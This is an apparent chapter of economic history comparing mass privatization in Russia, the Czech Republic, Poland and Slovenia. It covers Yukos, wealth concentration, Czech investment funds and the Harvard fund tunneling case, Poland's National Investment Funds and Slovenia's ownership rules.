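Yukos also tried to shrink the outsiders' stakes. The investor Kenneth Dart owned about 12 percent of three subsidiaries and resisted Khodorkovsky's plans for them in 1999. Khodorkovsky accused him of *greenmail*, or blocking a reorganization to get bought out at a high price. Yukos used what Treisman calls "various tricks" to reduce Dart's holding and eventually settled with him, but a worker with a few shares would have had nothing to bargain with.

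Share prices fit the critics' account of these years. Between October 1995 and the end of 1999, the market value of Yukos fell 64 percent, from $646 million to $235 million. The value of LUKoil, another Russian oil company, fell 30 percent. Treisman attributes the general decline mainly to low commodity prices and nervous foreign investors, but this does not explain why Yukos fell twice as far. Yukos's debts, which Khodorkovsky put at $3 billion when he bought in, may explain part of the difference.

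Khodorkovsky then bought more of Yukos's shares, hired twenty foreign executives, brought in Western oil-service firms and appointed independent directors. The company's reported pretax profit rose 36-fold between 1996 and 2001. A company can report higher profits just by no longer hiding revenue, so this figure may overstate the improvement. Output is harder to fake, and between 1999 and 2003 it rose by 62 percent at the three oil companies that oligarchs had bought through loans for shares, 46 percent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, and 15 percent at three state-owned companies.

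Much of the disagreement comes from when each account was written. The critics wrote in 1999, at the end of the looting, and Treisman wrote after the boom. Both accounts can fit the same owner. Someone who owns half of a company gains by diverting its profits, but once he has bought out nearly everyone else, he would mostly be stealing from himself. Small shareholders did not benefit from this change, because the squeeze came before the boom. Khodorkovsky did not keep his gains either, because from 2003 the government pursued Yukos for taxes and broke it up.

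### Who owns Russia's wealth now

The newest estimates come from Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues (2025), in *World Inequality Report 2026*. They show how each country's household wealth is divided.

| Share of wealth | Russia | United States | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 47.0% | 34.8% | 30.2% |
| Richest 10% (including the 1%) | 74.6% | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Next 40% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 38.9% |
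| Bottom half | 2.9% | 1.0% | −0.8% |

(A negative share means that the group's debts exceed its assets.)

The figures in the Russian column are much less reliable than the others. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, explain that Russia has no wealth tax, no inheritance tax and no reliable survey of household wealth. They had only the *Forbes* list of billionaires, and estimated everyone else's wealth using a typical distribution from other countries, so the figures for ordinary households are closer to an educated guess. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues give Russia 4.5 out of 20 for data transparency, against 15.5 for the United States. Still, wealth is undoubtedly very concentrated at the top. *Forbes* listed a record 155 Russian billionaires in March 2026, with $695.5 billion between them, according to The Moscow Times' *Income Inequality in Russia Approaching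 Record Highs, Research Group Says* (2026).

Estimates of income are better because they can draw on tax records. Official figures badly understate inequality. They put the richest fifth of Russians' share of income at 47.6 percent in 2025, while Gómez-Carrera and colleagues estimate that the richest tenth alone received 50.8 percent in 2024. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the top tenth's share rose from under 25 percent in 1990–91 to over 45 percent in 1996, while the bottom half's fell from about 30 percent to less than 10 before partly recovering.

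Most of this happened before the lenders sold themselves the pledged shares, so loans for shares can't have caused it. Much of it came from inflation, because prices rose almost 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996 and pensions and low wages did not keep up. The top 1 percent's share, however, kept climbing after 1996, from about 16 percent to over 26 percent in 2008, while the stock market boomed. It then settled at 20 to 22 percent. One would expect the ownership of large companies to show up in this later rise.

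The top 1 percent receive 10 to 14 percent of income in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, a smaller share than in Russia. Novokmet and colleagues think part of the difference is probably explained by loans for shares and Russia's fast voucher program, which let small groups buy up vouchers cheaply. But the Czechs also privatized quickly with vouchers, so vouchers alone don't explain the difference. Foreigners also own much of the capital in Eastern Europe, so the profits from it don't count toward domestic top incomes, and wages are probably more unequal in Russia.

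Novokmet and colleagues also found little of the privatized companies' value in the recorded assets of Russian households. Households' financial assets were worth 70 to 80 percent of a year's national income in 1990, nearly all of it savings that inflation then destroyed. In 2008, after a decade of soaring share prices, they were worth little more than 70 percent. The researchers conclude that a small group holds much of the missing wealth abroad. To estimate this offshore wealth, they added up each year's unexplained gaps in Russia's balance of payments and the central bank's figures for sham trade deals, and assumed that the total grew as fast as the economy. By 2015 it had reached about 85 percent of national income (55 to 100 percent under other assumptions), roughly as much as all the financial assets that Russians held at home.

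### Apartments

From 1992, Russia also let tenants of state apartments become their owners for free. According to Novokmet and colleagues, the value of private housing rose from less than 50 percent of national income in 1990 to a peak of 250 percent in 2008–09, then fell to about 200 percent in 2015. For most families, the apartment was probably worth far more than anything they got for a voucher.

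Apartments surely have many more owners than large blocks of company shares do, but the richest tenth of Russians may still own at least about half of all housing by value. National totals for housing don't show how its value is divided, but estimates of total wealth limit how much everybody else could own. Total private wealth in 2015 was 350 to 400 percent of national income. If the richest tenth own 74.6 percent of it, everybody else owns wealth worth 90 to 100 percent of national income, which is about half the value of the housing. They could own that much housing only if they owned nothing else.

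The two estimates are for different years, but that makes little difference. Either expensive property in places like Moscow makes up most of the total, or the figure for the richest tenth is too high, which is quite possible given how it was estimated. Either way, housing was not distributed equally, because each family received the apartment it already lived in.

Still, an apartment was much easier to keep than the value of a share. The owner benefits by living in it and does not depend on a manager to pass on the benefits. Other owners cannot outvote her, and nobody can dilute her stake by issuing new shares. Tenants also had more time to decide. Vouchers expired in mid-1994, when hardly anyone could tell what a Russian company was worth, but many tenants waited until the late 1990s or the 2000s to claim their homes because they worried about repair bills or a Communist return to power.

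## How did Czech investment funds gain control, and what did citizens lose?

Czech citizens started from a much better position than Russians. In the first wave of Czech voucher privatization, voucher holders got 61 percent of the companies' shares and employees less than 1 percent, according to *Privatization and Opening the Capital Markets in the Czech and Slovak Republics* (Laštovička, Marcinčin and Mejstřík, 1994), so managers and workers could not take a majority before the public could bid. But most people gave their voucher points to investment funds, and a small number of fund groups gained control of most of the companies. The fee for vouchers was so low that many citizens could still profit. However, they had almost no influence over the funds, and some fund managers took the assets for themselves.

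### The voucher book and the two waves

Any citizen over 18 could buy a voucher book with 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, a quarter of the average monthly wage. The first wave covered all of Czechoslovakia. About 8.56 million people, nearly three-quarters of those eligible, took part and could bid for shares in 1,491 companies. Bidding began in 1992, and the new owners had their shares by June 1993.

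Czechoslovakia had split in two by then. The Czech Republic held a second wave, with a new voucher book and a new fee, which ended by early 1995. The first wave had included 988 Czech companies. The second added 676 more, along with unsold shares in 185 companies from the first, according to Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance*.

Before the bidding started, people could assign some or all of their points to a fund. Everyone else bid for companies directly, at prices that officials adjusted between rounds. Based on totals from Laštovička and colleagues, individuals spent about 24 points per share in the first wave, while funds spent about 35. A full book of points bought about 41 shares if its owner did the bidding and 29 if a fund did. The 29 shares weren't necessarily worth less than the 41, because the funds may have chosen better companies, where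 heavy demand had pushed up the price.

### Why people gave their points to funds

The government expected 4 to 5 million participants, but by January 10, well into the registration period, it had sold only 2 million voucher books. The funds then started advertising.

The most successful campaign came from Harvard Capital & Consulting, which had no connection to Harvard University. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, then in his twenties, promised people ten times their fee if they gave his funds their voucher points. A voucher book cost 1,000 crowns, so he was promising 10,000 crowns, or two and a half months' average wages. Over 800,000 people accepted, according to *Governance Czech-Up*, an April 1996 article in the trade magazine IR Impact.

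Other funds made similar offers. The investment company of Investiční banka, a large bank, offered to buy people out for 11,000 crowns, and the bank offered a 15,000-crown loan as an alternative. These examples come from Vychodil's (2001) master's thesis, *Ownership Concentration and Restructuring in Czech Manufacturing Sector*, which describes the funds in detail.

The promises could be cheap to keep, though they sounded extravagant. Each share had a face value of 1,000 crowns, and Harvard's funds got about 24 shares for each full book. They could pay out 10,000 crowns per book without a loss as long as the shares sold for more than about 42 percent of face value. Ordinary people had no good way to value any of the 1,491 companies, so a fixed cash sum was attractive.

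People who took the cash sold their income rights to the founder. Vychodil reports that banks became part-owners of their own funds by keeping these promises. Sellers made a large profit on the fee, but the 10,000 crowns they received was only about a third of the face value of the shares that an average voucher book had bought.

In the first wave, 5.8 million people gave all their points to a fund, and another 420,000 gave some of theirs. The funds collected about 71 percent of all points. There were 429 funds, but many had the same founder, and the 13 largest founders together collected 78 percent of the funds' points. Harvard came third, with 639 million points. The funds stayed dominant after the second wave, and in April 1996 they owned nearly 70 percent of Czech stock, according to IR Impact.

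### How points became control

In the first wave, each fund was a joint-stock company. A person who gave it points became a shareholder in the fund, and the fund became a shareholder in the companies it bid for. The founder's management company ran the fund for a fee.

Almost anyone could start an investment fund. The founder needed 100,000 crowns of capital (about $3,600), a professionally qualified supervisory board, a bank to act as depository, and a license, which was a formality. The government trusted the public to choose the most credible funds, which it assumed would be the ones run by banks.

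Harvard's success without a bank behind it alarmed the government. In January 1992, before the bidding began, ministers limited what funds could own:

- A fund could put no more than 10 percent of its capital into one company's securities.
- It could own no more than 20 percent of any company.
- Funds with the same parent company could together own no more than 40 percent of any company.

A May 1992 law also limited the management company's annual fee to 2 percent of the fund's assets or 20 percent of its profit.

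These caps prevented any single founder from owning a majority, but three funds acting together often held one. Bank funds spread their points over hundreds of companies, while Harvard concentrated on 51 and often bought up to the limit.

A fund also didn't need a majority of the shares to win a vote, because few small shareholders came to meetings. If too few came to the first meeting, the company could hold a second one on the same day with whoever was there. Laštovička and colleagues therefore counted only the votes of large investors. By this method, a fund with 20 percent of the shares has half of the votes if the only other large investors are two with 10 percent each. They estimated that the largest fund alone controlled 146 of 949 companies, and that the five largest funds in each company could together control 754. The second figure assumes rival funds cooperate, so it is best read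 as an upper limit.

Shareholders in a fund had even less power over its managers. They could in theory vote to replace the management company, but many funds had signed six- to ten-year management contracts that they could not cancel. Before the second wave, founders also gained the option of setting up a mutual fund, which is legally a joint account, so its members had no votes.

This lack of control lowered the price of fund shares. Vychodil, citing the law professor John Coffee, reports that many funds traded at discounts of up to 80 percent. At an 80 percent discount, a fund share backed by company shares worth 1,000 crowns sold for 200. Normally an investor would buy up such a fund, dismiss the managers and collect the difference, which would drive the price back up. The long contracts made this impossible, so the discount could last. People who sold at these prices lost most of the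 value of their investment, even if nobody had stolen anything.

### Banks, funds and the state

The state could still indirectly influence the companies it had just given away, through banks whose investment companies ran funds that held shares in them. It kept 40 to 45 percent of each of the three largest banks, Česká spořitelna, Investiční banka and Komerční banka. The reformers had barred state companies from founding funds, but they allowed these banks to do so. In the first wave, the three banks' funds collected about a third of the voucher points that went to funds, or about a quarter of all points.

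The 1992 law was supposed to stop banks from owning each other by prohibiting any fund "established by banks" from investing in a bank. Banks easily avoided the prohibition because their wholly owned investment companies had established the funds. Some funds bought shares in the bank that managed them, so some banks indirectly owned part of themselves. Coffee suggests that the government tolerated this because it protected Česká spořitelna from a takeover by Harvard.

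Bank ownership also created a conflict of interest, since a bank might lend to a weak company because its fund owned shares in it, or push a strong one to borrow more than it needed. Many Czech observers thought this was common and called it "banking socialism", but the evidence is less clear. Vychodil cites a study of company data from 1993 to 1995 that found no sign of banks giving their companies loans they didn't need.

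### Share swaps and the escape from the fund rules

After the bidding ended, the funds started trading with each other. Czechs called this trading in 1995 and early 1996 the third wave of privatization. *Firm Ownership Structures* (Kočenda and Valachy, 2002) describes it as chaotic, largely unregulated and often legally questionable.

Funds did much of their trading by swapping shares. Suppose two funds each own 10 percent of a brewery and 10 percent of a steelworks. After a swap, one owns 20 percent of the brewery and the other owns 20 percent of the steelworks. Both have gained influence without spending cash. But if the steelworks shares were worth twice as much as the brewery shares, the members of the fund that took the brewery shares have lost money, and there is no price from which they could find out.

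Most observers thought that over 90 percent of share trading took place off the exchange. Some of this was innocent, because selling a large block on such a thin market would have pushed the price down steeply. But trading off the exchange also let managers hide bad deals. IR Impact reported a frenzy of trades at undisclosed prices, some with settlement dates far ahead, and foreign investors suspected that share prices no longer reflected what companies were worth.

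The 20 percent cap applied only to funds, so a fund could get around it by working with a partner that was not a fund. Harvard teamed up with Stratton Investments, a company owned by the financier Michael Dingman. In November 1995 the two fought the Swedish company AssiDomän for control of the paper producer Sepap. AssiDomän had 34 percent of the shares, but Stratton and Harvard won 57 percent of the votes, filled the board with allies and removed the top five executives. A few months later Harvard placed five of its employees on the board of Fatra, a chemical company. Stratton said it would soon own Harvard's 52 percent stake in Fatra, which was well above the 40 percent that one founder's funds could legally own together. Harvard's brokerage arm, which was not a fund, may have held part of that stake.

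These deals may well have been good for Kožený and Dingman, but members of the Harvard funds had reason to worry, because Harvard was selling some of its best shares to pay for the strategy. Creditanstalt, an Austrian bank that had run competing funds, calculated that Harvard's largest fund had lost over 2 percent over a period when its original portfolio would have gained over 28 percent. If that was right, the trading left members about 23 percent worse off than if the managers had kept the original portfolio. Harvard objected that the calculation left out the shares it had sold to Dingman.

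Parliament tightened the fund law in mid-1996 and required funds to diversify more. But before the new rules took effect, a fund could turn itself into an industrial holding company. Many did, including most of the large funds without a bank behind them. Converted funds paid higher taxes, but their managers were no longer bound by the diversification rules or the 20 percent cap. The funds' members now owned shares in an ordinary company under the same managers, and they lost the legal protections for small shareholders in a fund.

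### What happened to the Harvard money

The best-documented case of *tunneling*, the Czech word for draining a company or fund from the inside, is Harvardský průmyslový holding (Harvard Industrial Holding). It was one of the Harvard funds before it became a holding company, and it had about 250,000 shareholders.

The holding went into liquidation in August 1997. Boris Vostrý, who had chaired its board, became the liquidator, responsible for collecting its assets, paying its debts and distributing the remainder to shareholders. He organized a tender to sell everything the holding owned, which had a book value of 19.9 billion crowns. According to an account of the dispute on epravo.cz, a Czech legal site, a court found fault with how he had run the tender and removed him, partly to stop further transfers of assets abroad. In late 2000 the court appointed a new liquidator, Zdeněk Častorál.

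By then Kožený had diverted much of the money to shell companies in Cyprus, according to the law firm Milbank (2014). He had moved to the Bahamas, where authorities refused to extradite him. The Czech authorities were slow, and the holding's head, Karel Staněk, complained in epravo.cz's *Harvardské fondy žalují stát* that the justice ministry had not translated the arrest warrant into English within six months.

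A Prague court tried Kožený and Vostrý in their absence in 2010 and convicted them of fraud, sentencing Kožený to ten years and Vostrý to nine. It found that money had left the company's accounts for dubious investment deals, according to Radio Prague International's *Kožený sentenced to ten years in absentia*. The court put the damage at about 16 billion crowns, roughly $570 million at the mid-1990s exchange rate, and ordered Kožený to pay about $410 million to the holding and its shareholders. Both men appealed, arguing that their trial had been unfair, but the Supreme Court upheld their sentences, according to Radio Prague International's *Supreme Court confirms jail sentence for Viktor Kožený*.

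Shareholders found it much harder to collect the money. In 2015 a man who had owned his shares since voucher privatization asked Prague's municipal court (Městský soud v Praze) to appoint additional liquidators. He said shareholders had not received a single crown in almost fifteen years under Častorál. The holding's lawyer agreed that it had paid them nothing and said this was because the liquidation was still going on.

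Častorál testified that he had recovered over 100 million crowns between 2004 and 2008, about 0.6 percent of the damage. A table of expenses in the court's file shows that the liquidation cost 108.6 million crowns between 2003 and 2014, and Častorál said that a little over half of the money had gone to lawyers. The liquidation therefore seems to have cost about as much as he recovered. The shareholder also claimed that the holding was so short of cash that it had asked a New York court to lower the deposit to $500 for its claim on $22 million.

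The court found that no shareholder-approved auditor had checked the accounts since 2010. It appointed two insolvency specialists to work alongside Častorál, citing the complexity of the case, his age, and his technical rather than legal or economic training. Častorál accused the shareholder of having received about 25 million crowns from the trusts that held the diverted assets. The court did not rule on the accusation. If it was true, a few well-connected shareholders recovered some money while the others were still waiting.

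Kožený never served his sentence. In September 2026 he was in a long-term care facility in the Bahamas with brain damage, according to Novinky's *Finančník Kožený skončil na Bahamách v LDN*. Blesk's *Viktor Kožený na Bahamách* (2026) quotes a source who thought Kožený had probably had a stroke.

If the Harvard fund kept its promise, someone who sold a share for 10,000 crowns did far better than someone who trusted the fund and stayed. Members of bank funds mostly faced steep discounts rather than an empty company. But Harvard collected the third-most points of any fund in the country, so its members were a sizable group.

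### How concentrated ownership became

Kočenda and Valachy measured the largest owner's share each year from 1996 to 1999 in 645 voucher-privatized companies and 105 companies that had not been in the voucher program.

| Average share of the largest owner | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 645 voucher companies | 38.9% | 42.8% | 48.6% | 51.8% |
| 105 other companies | 32.9% | 32.6% | 36.4% | 38.0% |

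In three years, the average voucher company went from having one dominant shareholder to a majority owner. The number of voucher companies whose largest owner held 35 percent or less fell from 317 to 151. Concentration was also hard to reverse. Of the companies whose largest owner held over 63 percent in 1996, 79 percent were still in that group in 1999.

Ownership became more concentrated in the other companies too, but by only 5 percentage points, compared with 13 in the voucher companies. Vouchers may not explain the whole difference. The government chose which companies went into the program, and 105 is a fairly small number for comparison. The 645 also include only companies with complete ownership records for all four years, so companies that collapsed or disappeared from the records are missing.

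The largest owner was sometimes the state, so the figures do not always show who gained. Where it was an investment fund, its average stake rose from 27.9 percent to 45.9 percent. A single fund obeying the 20 percent cap could not have owned that much, so presumably many of these "funds" had become holding companies by then, or the database counted several funds with the same founder as one. Kočenda found that industrial companies gained the most ground as largest owners over these years and were the least likely to be replaced. Where an industrial company was the largest owner, the citizens' fund might no longer have been involved.

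Kočenda and Valachy also give averages for earlier years, but these come from a different set of companies, which changes over time and includes many that were never in the voucher program. In these averages, which cover companies listed on the Prague exchange, the largest owner's share rises from 55.9 percent in 1993 to 60.1 percent in 1995, then drops to 42.0 percent in 1996. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that ownership suddenly spread out, because the number of companies also falls from 3,635 in 1995 to 1,966 in 1996, and no company has data for all the years.

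The figure for 1993 can't be right for the voucher companies. According to counts by Laštovička and colleagues, at most about 80 of 949 companies had one owner with over 40 percent after the first wave. Even if those owners had held 100 percent, and the largest owner of every other company had held exactly 40 percent, the largest owner's average share would have been only 45 percent. The true average must have been much lower, since the largest fund had over 20 percent in only 102 companies. The largest owner's share in voucher companies therefore probably rose from the start, and the study that begins in 1996 misses the first part of the increase, including most of the swaps.

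### Did the reforms come too late?

The government had deliberately postponed regulation, arguing that the best institutions grow from below and that officials should correct problems as they appear. Dušan Tříska, one of the program's architects, later called this "liberalism in extreme".

The most important corrections came in 1998, five years after the stock market opened. The government created a Securities Commission, the first agency dedicated to supervising the market, and gave it considerable independence and stronger sanctions than the courts had. The same year, the fund law reduced the 20 percent cap to 11 percent, and the state began selling its shares in the big banks, which reduced its indirect control of the companies. By mid-2001, only Komerční banka remained unsold.

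For most voucher holders this was too late. The swaps had taken place three years earlier, and the Harvard holding had been in liquidation since 1997. In the average voucher company, the largest owner already held almost half the shares. Many of the most aggressive funds had stopped being funds, so the lower cap no longer applied to them. Vychodil writes that the fund industry's association also acted late, adopting ethical rules in mid-1996, after the worst funds had already cheated their shareholders and left.

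An earlier commission would probably have helped, but would not have been enough. In a survey of 50 managers, consultants and academics that Vychodil cites, Czech regulators scored 4.0 out of 7 for protecting investors, while the courts scored 1.5. The country's total was 11 out of 28, compared with 16 for Poland and 4 for Russia. These are opinions, given after the 1998 reforms, which should have raised the regulators' score. Still, the Harvard case supports the respondents' view of the courts, since shareholders won a large award and collected almost nothing.

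Prevention would have been much easier than a later remedy. The government had one good opportunity in 1996, when it decided to tighten the rules and knew that some funds were considering giving up their fund status to avoid them. It could have applied the caps to converted funds too, or let a fund convert only after offering every member the value of their share of the assets in cash. A manager who wanted to control a large group of industrial companies would then have had to buy out the citizens at a fair price first.

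## Did stricter rules in Poland and Slovenia keep ownership spread?

Poland and Slovenia both decided in advance how to divide each company's shares and limited how large some stakes could grow, but ownership did not stay spread for long. By 2000 the largest owner held half the shares of the average Polish company in the program, about the same as in the Czech Republic. In Slovenia the largest owner held only 31 percent on average at the end of 1999, but this figure was also rising, and funds linked to the state held much of the rest. Poland's rules probably made outright theft harder. Even so, Poles who kept their shares saw the price fall by more than half in three years, while the funds paid very high but legal management fees.

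### Poland's fifteen funds

The Polish program covered 512 mostly medium-sized companies that held about a tenth of state-owned assets, according to *Secondary Privatization in Poland (Part II)* (Błaszczyk, Górzyński and colleagues, 2001). Planning began in 1991, but politicians argued over which companies to include and who should get what, and the program only started in 1995. Many of the better companies left during the wait.

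Like the Russian reformers, the designers distrusted scattered ownership, but they gave every company a dominant shareholder from the start instead of waiting for one to emerge. The government set up 15 National Investment Funds and divided each company's shares in the same way:

- 33 percent went to one "lead" fund, which was supposed to turn the company around.
- 27 percent went to the other 14 funds, just under 2 percent each.
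- 15 percent went to the employees for free.
- 25 percent stayed with the state.

Each fund led about 34 companies. Professional managers, mostly consortia of Western and Polish banks and consulting firms, ran all but one of the funds under ten-year contracts. According to *The emergence of large shareholders in mass privatized firms* (Grosfeld and Hashi, 2005), the government hoped that foreign firms with a reputation to protect would behave as they did at home.

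The lead fund also could not raise its stake in a company above 33 percent until the company joined the stock exchange or issued new shares. To join the exchange, a company had to meet strict listing criteria, whereas Czech voucher companies had started trading without publishing a prospectus. On the Warsaw exchange, an owner whose stake passed a certain level had to offer to buy out the other shareholders.

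The ceiling applied to the lead fund but not to whoever bought the company from it. The 15 funds together held 60 percent of each company, so a buyer who acquired all their shares immediately had a majority.

### Who took over the companies

Grosfeld and Hashi followed 439 of the 512 companies, leaving out those that went bankrupt or had missing data. The largest owner's average share rose from 33.9 percent in 1996 to 50.3 percent in 2000, close to the 51.9 percent they found for Czech voucher companies in 1999. The exclusions make little difference, since the same researchers' earlier calculation for all 512 companies, which Błaszczyk and colleagues reproduce, gives 48.3 percent for 2000.

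| Largest owner in 2000 | Polish companies | Average stake |
|---|---|---|
| National Investment Fund | 199 | 37.3% |
| Domestic company | 124 | 61.3% |
| Foreign investor | 52 | 75.1% |
| Individual | 39 | 57.5% |
| Employees | 13 | 55.3% |
| State | 12 | 18.7% |

The two countries differed widely despite their similar averages. In the median Polish company, the largest owner held 33 percent in every year from 1996 to 2000, while the Czech median rose from 36 to 50 percent. The largest owner's share grew in only half of the Polish companies (219 of 439), compared with three-quarters of the Czech ones (491 of 652). The Polish companies that kept their original division of shares were mostly those the funds had not yet sold. In most of the others, a buyer took a majority.

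Citizens don't necessarily lose from such a sale. If a fund sells its third of a factory to a foreign investor at a good price, the cash belongs to the fund, and so to its shareholders. Błaszczyk and colleagues found that funds that had sold more companies to foreigners had higher share prices (a correlation of 0.82 across the 15 funds). Perhaps those funds had better companies to sell, but the result doesn't suggest that foreigners were buying them at giveaway prices.

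### Did the law still matter?

Grosfeld and Hashi also estimated how a company's profitability (earnings before tax and depreciation, divided by assets) was related to the chance that its largest owner's stake had grown. They held constant the company's size, debt, investment, industry and type of owner. In the Czech Republic, stakes were clearly more likely to grow in more profitable companies, but in Poland profitability made no clear difference. Majority owners were more common in Poland's less profitable companies, though this result is no longer statistically significant once the estimate accounts for the type of owner.

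Grosfeld and Hashi interpret these results using the "law matters" theory. Under this theory, ownership should be more concentrated where the law protects small shareholders badly, because investors there only feel safe with a large stake. Poland had a much better reputation for regulation than the Czech Republic, but its ownership was not less concentrated, so Grosfeld and Hashi conclude that investor protection was probably rather weak in both countries. They think the law still had an indirect effect. In their view, Czech investors avoided increasing their stakes in weak companies because they had too little legal protection, while Polish investors felt safe enough to buy more of a weak company and try to improve it.

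This is possible, but weak law mainly endangers small shareholders, and the largest owner is best placed to exploit it. Someone who planned to drain a company would also prefer a profitable one, so the Czech result fits tunneling at least as well as it fits caution.

The Polish result may have more to do with the sellers than the buyers, because the funds wanted to get rid of weak companies. Błaszczyk and colleagues report that individuals and employees often took over small, struggling companies for low or even symbolic prices.

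The Polish profitability figures are averages for 1995 to 1999, so for a company sold in 1997 they include two years under the new owner. They are therefore not clean evidence of what attracted the buyer. With only two countries to compare, it is also hard to separate the effect of the law from that of other differences between the programs.

The comparison within Poland is better evidence that rules can slow concentration. Companies on the Warsaw exchange were less likely than the others to have a majority owner, and their largest owner's stake was less likely to have grown, after allowing for size and profitability. The duty to offer to buy everyone else's shares made takeovers expensive, and small shareholders had more information and could sell at a public price. But only 36 of the 512 companies were on the exchange in 2000, and they were generally among the best, so they may have differed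 from the others in ways the estimates don't capture.

### What Polish citizens received

About 27.8 million Polish adults could buy a certificate for a nominal charge, and over 95 percent of them did so between November 1995 and November 1996. Holders could exchange each certificate for one share in each of the 15 funds.

Poles didn't have to choose a fund, so a promoter like Viktor Kožený couldn't win them over with advertisements. Everyone had the same spread of investments, so nobody could end up with only the worst fund. The state kept 15 percent of the funds' shares to reward the managers, and the other 85 percent was for citizens.

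People could sell their certificates freely, and Polish banks began buying them as soon as distribution started. The certificates began trading on the Warsaw exchange in July 1996, and the funds' own shares followed in June 1997. After that the price mostly fell.

| End of year | Price of one share in each of the 15 funds |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 122.55 zlotys |
| 1998 | 65.65 zlotys |
| 1999 | 59.77 zlotys |
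| 2000 | 53.78 zlotys |

A person who sold at the end of 1997 got about $35 at the exchange rate of the time, and a person who waited three more years got about $13. Błaszczyk and colleagues say the people who had kept their shares and expected them to gain value were the most disappointed.

Many people did sell. Citizens were meant to hold 85 percent of the funds' shares, but investors with less than 5 percent of a fund held almost 50 percent at the end of 1998 and 41 percent two years later. Citizens' share was lower than 41 percent, because that figure includes small holdings of banks and other institutions.

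By the end of 2000, the three largest shareholders of the average fund together held about 42 percent of its shares, enough for control because so many of the others were small. Two Polish banks and PZU, the country's largest insurer, controlled 11 of the 15 funds. Once an investor controlled one fund, it could use that fund's money to buy shares in another.

### Why investors wanted control of shrinking funds

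Banks competed to control funds whose shares kept falling. Błaszczyk and colleagues think the banks mainly wanted the management contracts. Whoever controlled a fund's supervisory board could give the contract to their own firm.

Suppose a bank owns 30 percent of a fund and all of the firm that manages it, and the fund pays the firm 10 million zlotys. The bank bears 3 million of that fee as a shareholder in the fund, and the other shareholders bear the remaining 7 million. Since the bank's firm receives the full 10 million, the bank gains 7 million, minus the cost of managing the fund, and so it profits from a high fee even if the fund does badly.

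The funds' management fees were high. Each fund's managers got a fixed $2.5 million to $3 million a year, and until 1999 this did not fall when the fund had fewer companies left to manage. They also got fund shares as a performance bonus, but the fixed fee made up 83 percent of their pay. By the end of 2000, the 15 funds had cost 756 million zlotys to manage, equal to 42 percent of their combined stock market value that year. The figure was 91 percent at one fund and 12 percent at the fund that had no management firm until 1999.

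The fees don't explain most of the fall in price, though. Each fund had roughly 31 million shares, and the fixed fees for 1998 to 2000 came to 349 million zlotys, or about 11 zlotys for a set of 15 shares. The price of a set fell by 69 zlotys in that time. Investors presumably also marked the shares down because the contracts still had years to run, but the companies were doing badly too.

### Fewer thefts, but a small gift

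Poland seems to have had no case on the scale of the Harvard funds. One likely reason is that the government founded the Polish funds, so an unknown promoter could not start one with little capital. Another is that the funds' supervisory boards could dismiss the managers, and they ended six management contracts before the end of 1998. Until then the state mostly controlled the boards, because it voted the shares for all unexchanged certificates. Many Czech funds could not cancel their management contracts.

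The state could still intervene later, but only as an investor. In 1999 two funds managed by Everest Capital lost 65 percent and 50 percent of their equity. The treasury wanted Everest out, and PZU, still mostly state-owned, bought enough shares in the two funds to take control and end Everest's contracts. Small shareholders could not have done this by themselves. PZU also had its own management firm, which earned fees from other funds.

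State control also caused problems. The boards were full of political appointees, many with little financial experience, who quarreled with the foreign managers over whether to repair the companies or sell them. Błaszczyk and colleagues consider the first three years largely lost.

It is hard to say whether Poles or Czechs did better overall. The luckiest Czechs did far better in cash, since Harvard's promised payment of 10,000 crowns was worth about $360, ten times what a Pole could get at the end of 1997. But each Pole's share was small because Poland put about a third as many companies into its program and divided them among several times as many people, not because its rules were stricter.

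The worst results were much worse in the Czech Republic. Harvard shareholders who stayed were still waiting for a payment in 2015, and other funds traded at discounts of up to 80 percent. A Pole who held on from 1997 to 2000 lost 56 percent of the market price. (These are different measures, and a fall in price can reverse, so the comparison is rough.)

### Slovenia's compromise

Slovenian politicians spent three years arguing over whether companies should go to their workers or to outsiders, and then gave something to everyone. Citizens received certificates that they could exchange for shares in companies or in privately managed funds. According to Simoneti, Böhm and colleagues (2001), in *Secondary Privatization in Slovenia*, the law divided a typical company like this:

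- 10 percent went to a state pension fund and 10 percent to a state fund for compensating former owners.
- 20 percent went to private funds in return for the certificates they had collected.
- 20 percent went to managers and to current and former employees for their certificates.
- The company's managers and employees chose what to do with the other 40 percent. They could buy it cheaply themselves, offer it to the public or the private funds for certificates, or sell it to an outside company.

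Insiders usually bought as much as they could afford. In a sample of 183 companies, insiders (including former employees) started with 44 percent of the shares, the two state funds with 22 percent, private funds with 19 percent and the state itself with 8 percent. Outside companies that wanted to run the business had only 2 percent.

The law gave blocks of shares to several funds, so no single owner held a large stake at first. Simoneti and colleagues measured the largest owner's share when each company finished privatizing and again at the end of 1999.

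| Type of company | Largest owner at first | Largest owner, end of 1999 | Shareholders remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the stock exchange | 16.0% | 25.4% | 61% |
| Unlisted, insiders in the majority | 17.2% | 32.2% | 71% |
| Unlisted, insiders and funds about equal | 24.2% | 34.5% | 77% |
| All | 19.1% | 30.7% | 62% |

These figures are well below the Polish and Czech ones, but they understate how concentrated control was. Employees tended to vote together, and so did the funds, which left many companies with two rival camps instead of hundreds of independent shareholders. Slovenian companies also had less time to change, since some finished privatizing only in 1998.

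Companies listed on the stock exchange lost shareholders fastest, but their largest owners increased their stakes the least. Shareholders could sell easily at a public price, and presumably many of the shares went to investors who were not seeking control. Simoneti and colleagues suggest that takeover rules restrained large owners, or that funds had less reason to build big stakes when they could sell at any time. As in Poland, the listed companies were larger and stronger, which made a big block of shares more expensive, so the rules can't fully explain the difference.

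### How owners got around the Slovenian rules

Three of Slovenia's protections worked badly.

Employees in Slovenia had to wait two years before selling shares they had received for certificates. They could not sell shares bought on credit until they had paid for them, which could take five years. Buyers got around these rules by signing contracts to take the shares later at a low price and collecting blank proxies in the meantime. The proxies let buyers vote the shares immediately, giving them control while employees still owned the shares on paper. Slovenia later banned these proxies.

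No shareholder could own more than 5 percent of a private fund. Fund managers got around this limit by having people with no formal connection to them buy shares, and so gained control of the funds they managed. The managers' fees depended on the book value of the fund's assets, not the share price, so they could still earn well when the shares were cheap.

The takeover law required anyone whose stake in a company reached 25 percent to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares, and to make another offer at 40 percent. The rule was sensible, but parliament passed it only at the end of 1997, after a lot of ownership had changed hands.

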